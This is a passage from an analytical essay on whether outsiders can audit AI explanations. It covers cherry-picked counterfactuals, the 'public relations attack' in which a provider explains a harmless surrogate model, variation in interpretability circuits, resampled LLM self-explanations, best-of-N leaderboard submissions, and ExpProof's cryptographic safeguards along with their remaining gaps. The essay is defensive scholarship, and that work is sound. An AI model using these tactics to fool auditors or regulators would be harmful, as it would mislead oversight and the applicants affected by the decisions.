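Each counterfactual gives the group two decisions. The bank refused the applicant as she was, and it claims it would have accepted her with the changed values. The group can search these decisions for contradictions. If the bank told Alice that €40,000 and five years of work would have been enough but refused another woman with exactly those values in the same month, either the explanation is false or the bank changed its model in between.

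A feature's absence from the explanations is harder to interpret. If none of the 200 explanations mentions gender, the group cannot apply the frequency test described earlier, because it has neither the model nor the method needed to measure how often gender appears in ordinary runs.

### When any model, method or ranking rule is possible

Hinns and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1 that nobody can detect cherry-picking if there are no limits on the models, methods and ranking rule the provider might have used. For any counterfactual the bank might report, some conceivable method always returns it, so the admissible explanation space contains every possible counterfactual. To rule out cherry-picking, an auditor would have to show that none of them ranks above the reported one, and in general no finite procedure can do this.

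The formal statement of the proposition removes the limits only on models and methods, but the proof also requires an open ranking rule. Suppose the bank had committed to ranking explanations by sparsity. Some conceivable model would have accepted Alice after a single change, so her two-feature explanation could not rank first, and the auditor could reject it immediately. That rejection would be worthless, because the same reasoning would reject every two-feature explanation from every bank. If the ranking rule is open too, the bank can always name one that puts its explanation first, and no evidence can count against that explanation.

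Real applicants also know that one bank refused them all, probably with one model, and the bank may have said what kind of model it is. Hinns and colleagues accept that detection is logically possible at this level of access but consider it infeasible under almost all realistic conditions. They argue for this claim but do not test it experimentally.

### Explanations that the declared model could not have produced

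If the type of model is declared, the group can test whether the explanations are consistent with it. In Proposition 4.2, Hinns and colleagues measure the flexibility of a family of models by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of records for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no decisions. For linear models with two features, it is three. According to the proposition, if the reported explanations together imply behaviour that needs a higher VC dimension than the declared family has, at least one explanation cannot have come from that family.

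One example is a rule that accepts women who earn more than €50,000 and men who earn €50,000 or less. No linear model can reproduce this rule, and a logistic regression trained on balanced data gets only about half the decisions right.

Two applicants are enough to expose a bank that uses this rule while claiming to use a linear model:

| Record | Where it comes from | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, €30,000 | Her application | Refused |
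| Woman, €70,000 | Her counterfactual | Accepted |
| Man, €70,000 | His application | Refused |
| Man, €30,000 | His counterfactual | Accepted |

A linear model adds points for income to points for gender and accepts anyone who reaches a threshold. The two refused records contain one woman, one man, one income of €30,000 and one of €70,000. The two accepted records contain the same values, so both pairs have the same total points. But the accepted pair must total at least twice the threshold and the refused pair must total less, so no linear model can produce these four decisions.

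The argument also refutes any scorecard that gives each income an arbitrary number of points, as long as the points for gender are separate. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000 in whole euros, such scorecards have a VC dimension above 100,000, because they can produce any pattern of decisions among women alone. Yet they cannot fit the four records in the table. A family that contains only the income-and-gender rule has a VC dimension of zero, because a single rule can't give both decisions on even one record. A pattern of decisions therefore does not "require" any particular VC dimension, and Proposition 4.2 uses the wrong measure.

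An auditor can check whether any single model in the declared family fits all the decisions that the explanations imply. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an auditor who keeps track of the set of models consistent with every decision and counterfactual so far. The paper assumes that the provider answers honestly, so the provider's own model always remains in the set. Without that assumption, an empty set means that the bank declared the wrong family, gave a false explanation or changed its model. For linear models, a standard optimisation program can quickly check whether any model fits, even with thousands of explanations.

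The check would not have caught Bob. If his model really is linear, all its true counterfactuals fit a linear model, including the ones he chose to report, and more applicants would not change that. The check can expose a false declaration but cannot reveal a withheld run. It is also of little use for a model family as flexible as large neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long favoured linear scorecards, but by custom, not because a law limits the complexity of their models.

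### How much one explanation rules out

The need for a restricted family of models is more general than this example. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, compare the models an auditor considers possible before and after seeing an explanation. The auditor starts with every model in the family that gives Alice the same result as the bank's model, then keeps only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit randomly assigned outcomes than the original set, so ruling out a few models isn't enough if the rest are just as flexible.

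By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function (roughly, any smooth scoring formula), and SHAP and Anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Such models can match the bank's model on Alice and behave in almost any way for other applicants. Counterfactuals become informative if we know a limit on how fast the score can change, and SHAP and Anchors become informative if we know the tree is shallow. A bank could therefore make its explanations more informative by disclosing such a limit. It could also attest that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of similar applicants.

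Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such additions, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations of this kind, but this goes too far for individual cases. A true counterfactual that changes only Alice's gender would barely reduce the flexibility of an unrestricted family, yet it would prove that gender affected her decision. Their measure concerns knowledge of the whole model, while an applicant contesting one refusal may need only one such fact.

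### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

A group that also includes accepted applicants has more information. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and explanation. The auditor cannot choose the cases or see inside the model.

A local explanation can be described as a region around a case together with a simple rule that should imitate the model inside that region. For Anchors, the region is a box, such as all applicants with an income below €30,000 and less than three years of work, and the rule gives everyone in it the same decision. For gradient-based methods, which measure how steeply the score changes with each feature, the region is a ball around the applicant and the rule is linear. LIME gives explanations of a similar form.

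Three quantities describe how well such explanations work:

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule and the model disagree.
- The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss reaches a threshold chosen by the auditor. If the threshold is 10%, and 30% of applicants received a rule that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people in its region, the explainability loss is 30%.
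- The locality is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region.

A region that contains only Alice has no local loss, because the rule "refuse" is correct for her, but the auditor learns only that she was refused. To test a rule, the auditor needs other people in the region. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 people are enough to estimate a local loss to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If the region covers 5% of applicants, a sample of about 3,700 applicants should contain that many. If it covers one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 1.85 million.

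The sample also has to be random. A group made up only of refused applicants will never find an exception to a rule that predicts refusal, because any exception would be someone the bank accepted.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that small regions are a real obstacle and not just a weakness of this simple method. For almost any population, any auditor and any locality λ, there are a model and a set of box-shaped explanations that defeat the auditor with fewer than roughly

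1/λ

cases, up to a constant factor and a slight change in the exponent. Defeat means that the estimate of the explainability loss is wrong at least a third of the time. The difficult part was to rule out an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions, each with only a few people in it. They constructed models for which a handful of cases from a region carries no information about which model is in use. In the other direction, they describe an auditor who splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half on the cases in the other. This works with a number of cases that also grows in proportion to 1/λ.

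### Three spheres in twenty dimensions

The result matters only if regions are small in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that they often are, using an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres. The model accepts cases on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. The explanation for a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball around that case and a linear rule that applies inside it.

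A linear rule divides space with a flat boundary. Because the spheres are curved, this boundary can pass between the outer and middle spheres only over a small patch. Elsewhere, a case on the middle sphere and its neighbour just outside end up on the same side, so the rule misclassifies one of them. An explanation can therefore be accurate only over a very small region. The theorem is that, with d features, either the local loss is at least one sixth or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

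With 20 features, this is 3⁻¹⁹, or about one case in 1.16 billion. An auditor who draws cases at random would need more than a billion draws, on average, to see another case in the region.

The figure of a billion comes from this waiting time, not from the general lower bound. With both of the auditor's error tolerances at 1%, the constants in the proof of that bound guarantee only that an audit of up to about 84,000 cases will fail, and they apply to box-shaped regions, not balls.

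The proof of the sphere theorem also contains a mistake. One step assumes that a cap reaching 60 degrees from its centre covers at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere, but in 20 dimensions it covers about 1%. The conclusion still appears to hold there, because the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of their radius, which is so small that a flat boundary fails on much narrower caps too. The example shows that accurate explanations can be extremely local, but not that this is usual, because few loan datasets are likely to look like this.

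Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make a plausible case that explanations of image classifiers are usually too local to audit. These explanations highlight particular pixels, and a rule based on those pixels would tell us little about almost any other photograph. But they do not measure locality on real data, and they accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Even in a table with many columns, a rule that uses only income and years of work may cover thousands of applicants. Their claim that groups of users can "never" audit explanations is therefore stronger than their evidence. Their results also do not cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or rule a list of SHAP values describes.

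Locality is also a pessimistic measure. It depends on the smallest region, so one unusual applicant with a tiny region makes it tiny for the whole bank. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of estimating the average decision in each person's region, and they say their results apply directly to auditing Anchors. In their analysis, the difficulty depends on the size of the largest group in which nobody is in anyone else's region. If that group has ten members, at most 2% of the population have regions that cover 0.1% of the population or less, so an auditor interested in average accuracy can largely ignore them.

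Many small, separate regions still require many cases, which Bressan and colleagues present as further support for the 2024 result. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the size of two kinds of group. In both kinds, no person falls within another's region. The first kind also requires that the possible models can produce every pattern of decisions, and the second that each person's region contains somebody with the opposite decision.

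They also show that the problem can be hard even when the auditor knows exactly how the model decides. If a region contains both accepted and refused types of applicant, its average depends on how common each type is, which the auditor cannot learn from the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see more access to the model as the only way forward, but an auditor with that access may also need data about the population.

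Even a perfect result would not rule out that the bank selects which accurate explanations to report. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below €30,000 and less than three years of work, and also every woman with an income below €40,000. Alice is in both groups. Either rule would explain her refusal with no local loss, so a bank that always reports the rule without gender would pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust, since accurate explanations can still mislead.

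### The bouncer problem

A dishonest provider may go further than Bob and invent its explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. They describe a "public relations attack" in which the provider makes a discriminatory decision about someone, builds a second model that ignores the sensitive features but gives that person the same result, and explains the second model instead of the one it used.

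A single explanation can never expose this, because there is always a harmless model that fits the decision, such as one that refuses this exact person and accepts everyone else. Half of all possible models that ignore the sensitive features agree with any given decision. The attack is simple for a decision tree. The provider removes each question about a sensitive feature and connects the tree directly to the branch that this person would have taken. In the paper's example, a club turns away guests in disguise if they are 60 or older. A 62-year-old in disguise hears only that the disguise was the reason.

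Comparing the outcomes for two people can expose the lie. If a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, the disguise cannot have been the whole reason for refusing the first person. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they agree on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if it uses the sensitive features and none if it ignores them.

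To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data. For each network, they took 50 people and replaced each person's employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign-worker status with those of each of the other 49. This reversed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Changing only the entry for sex and marital status reversed it in 0.27%. They calculate that, for 99% confidence of exposing the model, a user would need to test 160 pairs when all four entries change and 2,555 when only that one does, although arithmetic with the same rates gives about 107 and 1,700. If the user finds no such pair, the model may still discriminate in cases the user didn't test.

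These numbers are for a user who can submit invented applications, which the provider can hinder by limiting the number of queries. A group that pools real applications has to rely on chance to find matching pairs, which is realistic with Alice's three features. If 100 men and 100 women are spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of income band and years of work, about ten of the 10,000 possible man-woman pairs would match on both. With 20 other features, the group might find no match among thousands of people.

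If the model uses only these three features and had not changed, an accepted man with Alice's income and years of work would prove that gender mattered. He would not prove that Bob's explanation was false, because Bob claimed only that more income and more years of work would have changed the result, which was true. The bouncer claimed that the shoes were the reason, which implies that anyone else wearing those shoes would be turned away too. Comparing Alice with the accepted man would show that Bob left out gender, but not whether he had seen that it mattered.

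### Using explanations to audit the model

If the provider is honest, explanations can make an audit much faster. Yadav and colleagues examine how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing that feature alone can change the decision. An auditor without explanations can test random pairs of records that differ only in that feature. If 1% of pairs give different decisions, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

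For a linear model, a single counterfactual can be enough to show which features the model uses. The closest counterfactual turns a refusal into an acceptance with the smallest overall change, and it changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model. A feature it leaves unchanged therefore has zero weight, so the model does not use it. This holds only if features can change by any amount. Gender coded as 0 or 1 cannot change by a tenth, so the closest realistic record may leave it unchanged even though the model uses it.

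Other explanations help less reliably. An honest anchor can be so uninformative that it barely reduces the number of queries the auditor needs, but typical anchors more than halved the number needed to learn a linear model of the Adult data. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of questions that led to the decision. With these explanations, the auditor needed about 10 queries on average to discover that a tree trained on Adult used gender, compared with 160 to 299 using random pairs. On a dataset about credit card defaults, the averages were 17 to 54 queries with explanations and 176 to 905 without.

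The same shortcut makes it easier to mislead the auditor with selectively chosen explanations. Bob's explanation changes income and years of work but not gender. An auditor who assumed it was the closest counterfactual of a linear model would conclude after a single query that gender had no influence.

Yadav and colleagues discuss what to do when the provider may lie. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model and answer the queries, so that the provider cannot switch models for the audit. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them against the decisions. If a counterfactual is the closest one, as the provider claims, the model must refuse every record closer to the applicant. One closer record that the model accepts disproves the claim, and a group of applicants could find such a record among its own members.

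To confirm one anchor's accuracy this way to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 18,400 cases from its region by Hoeffding's inequality, whereas 300 random pairs would probably reveal a 1% sensitivity directly. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test pairs of records, without using the anchors, when they expect a provider to lie.

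## Does the same gap appear with large language models?

The models discussed so far sort applicants into accepted and refused, while a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes text. Developers and researchers report on such models in at least three ways: they describe the internal parts behind a behaviour, publish the model's explanations of its own answers, and publish test scores. In all three cases someone can do many runs and report only one, but outsiders can check some of these reports much better than others.

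### Explanations of a model's internal workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. They often report a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. If every behaviour had exactly one correct circuit, the number of attempts a researcher made before finding it would hardly matter.

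Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. The network therefore had about 45,500 explanations that met the field's criteria.

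The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had just one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. Some of these explanations may differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the totals probably overstate how many differ in ways a reader would care about.

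Language models are far larger than the toy networks, and nobody can list all their circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a narrower test on pre-trained language models from three families. The researchers took the group of neurons that a demonstration would report and tried every subset of it. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The toy networks may therefore exaggerate the problem for behaviours a model performs reliably.

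### How much circuits change with data and settings

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect example sentences that show the behaviour, and an altered version of each. For "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The altered sentence changes the names.
2. They replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the altered sentence and measure how much the output changes. Doing this for every connection is slow, so they mostly use an approximation.
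3. They combine the scores for each connection across all the examples.
4. They keep the connections with the highest scores.

The researcher makes a choice at every step. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of these choices on GPT-2 small, an older model that researchers often study, and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of examples and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

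Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. For one task on a Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an index of 0.086. Yet the circuits were about equally good, since each disagreed with the full model in roughly one case in five. A researcher could report either one, and anyone who repeated the procedure with the same examples and settings should get the same circuit.

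The results for another task are weaker evidence. The circuits for completing sentences like the one about Anna disagreed with the full Llama model in at least 69% of cases. They barely explained the behaviour, so unsurprisingly they also differed from one another. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results do not prove that several explanations are correct. Small samples or rough approximations may cause some of the variation, and better methods could reduce it.

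In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether such differences would change what a company tells a regulator. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment, then ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, all on the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim stated whether the behaviour arises mainly in the network's early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components take part.

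Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, early layers with many components, came from 41.1% of these combinations. The next most common, late layers with few components, came from 28.5%. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers.

A company could quickly find a combination that gave its preferred answer. Among the combinations that produced a circuit, 47.9% pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. If the company tried these combinations at random, it would need five attempts for a 95% chance of finding one that pointed to early layers, six for late layers and 34 for middle layers.

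Disclosing the seed would do little to limit this freedom. In Mahale's experiment, the seed selected the example sentences, and fixing it reduced the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the measure used to judge a circuit reduced the disagreement by about 14 points. An auditor of circuits therefore needs to ask which measures the company tried, whereas for DiCE random the seed was the more obvious thing to ask about.

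Many of the rival claims may come from poor circuits, so the 73.2% does not mean that thousands of good explanations contradict each other. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. The study also covers one small model and one task.

Mahale proposes that a company should list all the settings a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis under each, and report what share of them supports its claim. Even the most lenient standard in the study requires 80%, about twice what the most common claim achieved. A regulator would learn much more from this report than from a single circuit, but the company could still leave inconvenient settings off the list.

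Another safeguard is to run the same method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard software found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose internal signals correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive. If a method explains a random network as well as a trained one, its explanation is not evidence of anything the trained model learned.

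This control tests the method, not whether the report is complete. The usual statistical correction for false discoveries also depends on completeness, because it gets stricter as the number of tests grows. A reader who sees one significant result and does not know about 999 other tests will apply too weak a correction.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model writes its explanation by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities, so asking the same question again can produce a different explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, lists this variation among the reasons they are hard to evaluate.

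Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess Alice's application and publishes a transcript in which the model attributes the refusal to her income, but the model would mention her gender in 95% of its explanations. An honest bank that asked once would have a 5% chance of getting a transcript that didn't mention it. A bank that kept asking could raise that chance to 95% with 59 attempts, which might take a few minutes.

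Even if the bank had promised in advance to publish the first transcript, a single explanation that omits gender would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of explanations omit it. An auditor would again need 185 samples to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. The auditor should keep the original decision in the conversation and ask only for a new explanation; otherwise the model might change its decision too.

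Several studies indicate roughly how much such answers vary, although none of the figures below directly measures repeated explanations of one decision. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.664, where 1 would mean no measured difference. Answers about facts such as the publication reference scored 0.921, much higher than answers to open-ended questions. A request for reasons is also open-ended, so self-explanations may vary at least as much as the average answer. But this score measures similarity between texts, and two differently worded explanations can give the same reason.

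The wording of the request also matters. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) used three styles of prompt to get explanations from models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Counterfactual explanations of the same prediction often disagreed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated the aversiveness of their situation before and after using a tool that left their functional state unchanged. The ratings fell, for example from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. A provider can therefore choose among prompts as well as samples, and a published transcript might not include the instructions that came before the question.

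Whether a model's explanations are consistent does not settle whether they are faithful. If a model cited income in all 185 samples when gender had decided the case, the bank's transcript would be perfectly representative of the samples but give the wrong reason. Explanations that differ can also each be partly right, as when a model names income in one sample and gender in another and both mattered. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) has a dataset of 428,000 explanations for 85,000 decisions, about five per decision, but uses them to measure how well each explanation matches the decision. A good match for one explanation would not show how many others the provider had discarded.

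A language model's statement that income was the reason has no test as simple as the single query that confirms one of Bob's counterfactuals.

### Reported test scores

The best-documented case of making many runs and reporting only one concerns test scores. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Developers care about their models' rankings because journalists and companies treat them as a measure of quality.

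In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested several private variants of a model on the leaderboard before releasing one. They collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. A further 16 Meta variants were on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts depend on the models identifying their makers correctly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

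They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disagreed with much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It did not dispute the count of Meta's variants. It put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit disappears as new votes arrive.

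### What the best of N equally good variants gains

Both sides can be right about the identical copies. A 17-point difference is ordinary noise, and such noise makes it worthwhile to test several copies and report the best.

Suppose N variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x, the probability that all N are at most x is F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller whenever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score. Singh and colleagues prove that the difference is

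∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx.

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this equals σ times a number that depends only on N. The number is 0.56 for two variants and almost exactly 2 for 27.

The margins of error for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 11. On the standard scale for such scores, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties. About 1,000 votes would give a σ of 11, and 3,000 would give 6.3.

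| Equally good variants tested | Average gain in units of σ | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The 14-point gain in the last row is close to LMArena's figure of 11, and ties would bring it closer by reducing the noise. The gain is modest, but it is enough to overtake several models when scores are close.

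The paper by Singh and colleagues gives much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. One passage mentions a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another mentions about 50 points from 20. By the same calculation, the first would need a σ of 65 and the second a σ of 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the simulated spread arbitrarily, and noise alone would not produce gains that large with 1,000 votes per variant.

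Variants that differ in quality could produce the 50 points. If the total spread is 27 points and noise accounts for 11, about 8 of the 50 points are luck and the other 42 reflect a better model. LMArena regards the part due to quality as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. That is a fair defence if the public gets the winning variant. Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this. According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators say they rank only the final, publicly released model.

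New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If the winner of 27 equally good variants had 1,000 votes when the developer chose it and then receives 2,000 more, its average advantage falls from 22 points to about 7. Counting only the new votes would remove the advantage. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

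### Where the comparison with Bob breaks down

A fresh test can correct an inflated score even if nobody knows how many variants the developer discarded. Alice has no such remedy, because rechecking Bob's explanation, however accurately, would not reveal the one he withheld.

Unlike Bob's bank, the leaderboard also has a record keeper. Every private variant collects its votes on the operators' system, so the operators know how many variants a developer tested and how each one scored. They could disclose the missing runs themselves, but their policy is to publish results only for models that are available to the public. Singh and colleagues want them to publish all the scores permanently.

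In other respects outsiders are worse off with language models than with Bob. Researchers could rerun the circuit searches on GPT-2 and Llama because anyone can download those models. Many leading models are closed, meaning they run only on the developer's computers. An outsider can send questions to such a model, within the limits described for black-box audits, but cannot repeat a circuit search that needs its internal signals. If the developer publishes a circuit for a closed model, outsiders cannot even check that the declared procedure produces it.

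Hosted models also change. Willison (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that kept the model's name and had only a single tweet as release notes. An auditor who repeats a published question a few months later may therefore be questioning a different model. If the new explanation mentions gender and the published one did not, the company may have chosen which transcript to publish, the two samples may have differed by chance, or the company may have replaced the model.

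## Can cryptographic proofs show that no run was withheld?

Two cryptographic tools let outsiders check that a provider has not swapped its model for another, without seeing the model. Commitments fix hidden data, and zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation on hidden data is correct. Researchers have used these tools to prove that a provider ran its explanation program properly, with random numbers it could not choose. The tools are much less useful for finding out what else the provider ran.

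### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short string computed from some data and a random number. Bob could compute one from his model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and publish it before anyone applies for a loan. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that Bob cannot feasibly find other data that match the same string. Hiding requires the random number. If Bob committed to a seed between 1 and 50 without it, an auditor could compute the string for all 50 seeds and see which one matched.

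A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a public statement is true without revealing the private evidence for it. For example, the statement might be that the committed model refuses Alice, and the evidence would be the model's weights. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

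On its own, a cryptographic proof of a run only substitutes for rerunning it. Bob could prove that seed 7 produces the reported explanation even if he had tried a thousand other seeds first.

### How ExpProof fixes the random choices

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, take the choice of seed away from the provider. Their system explains decisions with LIME, where the seed determines the altered copies of a record. If a bank used it, Alice's application would go through these steps:

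1. Before taking any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and another to a random number of its own. The LIME settings are either public or under a commitment too. The model's general layout is public.
2. Alice sends her application and a random number that she has chosen.
3. The bank adds the two numbers to get a key. It feeds the key into a hash function, which turns it into a long series of random-looking values, and these determine the altered copies of Alice's record.
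4. The bank runs its model on the copies and fits the linear model.
5. It sends Alice the decision, the features with the largest weights in the linear model, and a proof.
6. Alice's computer checks the proof against the published commitments and her own number.

The bank must commit to its number before Alice sends hers, because if it chose second, it could produce any sum it liked. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, sums start again at 0 after 99, and the bank has committed to 37. If Alice picks her number at random, every sum is equally likely, and the bank would get a sum of 22, for example, only if she happened to send 85. Alice cannot control the sum either, because she does not know the bank's number. Yadav and colleagues trace commitments to a 1983 paper by Manuel Blum on flipping a coin by telephone, where two people who distrust each other face the same problem.

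Repeating the fitting procedure inside a proof would be slow, so the proof checks only the result. The bank supplies a second set of numbers that gives a lower limit on any linear model's error plus a penalty for complexity. The bank's model passes if its total is within a small margin of that limit. In principle, the margin leaves the bank a little freedom. For example, if gender and age are almost tied for last place on the list, the bank might be able to choose which one Alice sees.

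### What shared randomness adds to a rerun

If the bank can choose the seed, it can keep running LIME until a run hides the sensitive feature. With a jointly chosen key, if 1% of runs hide the feature, the chance that the explanation for one query hides it stays at 1%, however many runs the bank tries in private. The bank can still run LIME with other keys, but it cannot prove to Alice that any of those results came from her key. ExpProof makes extra runs useless for that query, but it does not show whether the bank made any.

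This works only if Alice's number comes from her. If the bank's website generates it, the bank controls both numbers. An outside auditor who receives a file of old proofs has a similar problem, because the bank could have invented a thousand customer numbers and kept the proof it preferred. Applicants would have to sign their numbers, or keep a record of them, before anyone else could rely on the file.

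### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on Adult, German Credit and a third dataset about credit, which have 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and their random forests had only five or six trees. LIME used 300 altered copies and listed five features. Across the versions of standard LIME they tried on the neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most about 13 KB.

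They also tested BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision and runs LIME around that record. This helps in clear-cut cases, where all the altered copies may receive the same decision, so that LIME has no difference to explain. But the search needs many more model outputs, and the proof has to cover each one. The table gives averages for the version of each method that they consider most practical.

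| | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

At these speeds, a bank that refuses 50,000 people a year could prove every LIME explanation of a small neural network in about 41 days on one 64-processor server like theirs. BorderLIME on a small random forest would take 294 days. A bank could manage this much computation, but these models are far smaller than many in commercial use.

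### What remains open

The jointly chosen key applies to one query to one committed model. Three of the gaps described here are inferences from the protocol's design, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a fourth.

Before committing, the bank could train 50 models, try each with several LIME settings on past applicants, and choose the combination whose explanations mention gender least. Every later proof would be valid, and the commitment would not reveal the earlier trials.

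The bank can also abandon a query. It knows its own number, so it can compute the explanation as soon as Alice's number arrives. If it dislikes the result, it can report a technical fault and ask her to start again. When 10% of keys give an explanation without gender, one restart raises the bank's chance of getting such an explanation to 19%, and nine restarts raise it to 65%. Alice can defend against this simply by sending the same number again. The key and the explanation will then be the same, as long as the bank's commitments have not changed.

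Repeated queries can help the applicant too. If the bank allowed Alice to send 100 different numbers, she would receive 100 proven explanations and could see how often gender appeared. This would let her test whether the explanation is representative without access to the model. Generating the proofs for a small neural network would take the bank about two hours, so it would probably limit such requests.

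A third gap is that the bank could publish different commitments for different groups of applicants. Each proof would match the commitment its recipient saw, so applicants could detect this only by comparing commitments.

Finally, the bank can train its model to look harmless. Yadav and colleagues accept that their system cannot prevent this, since the proof covers the explanation and not how the model was trained. They suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training to address this.

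### Proofs of training

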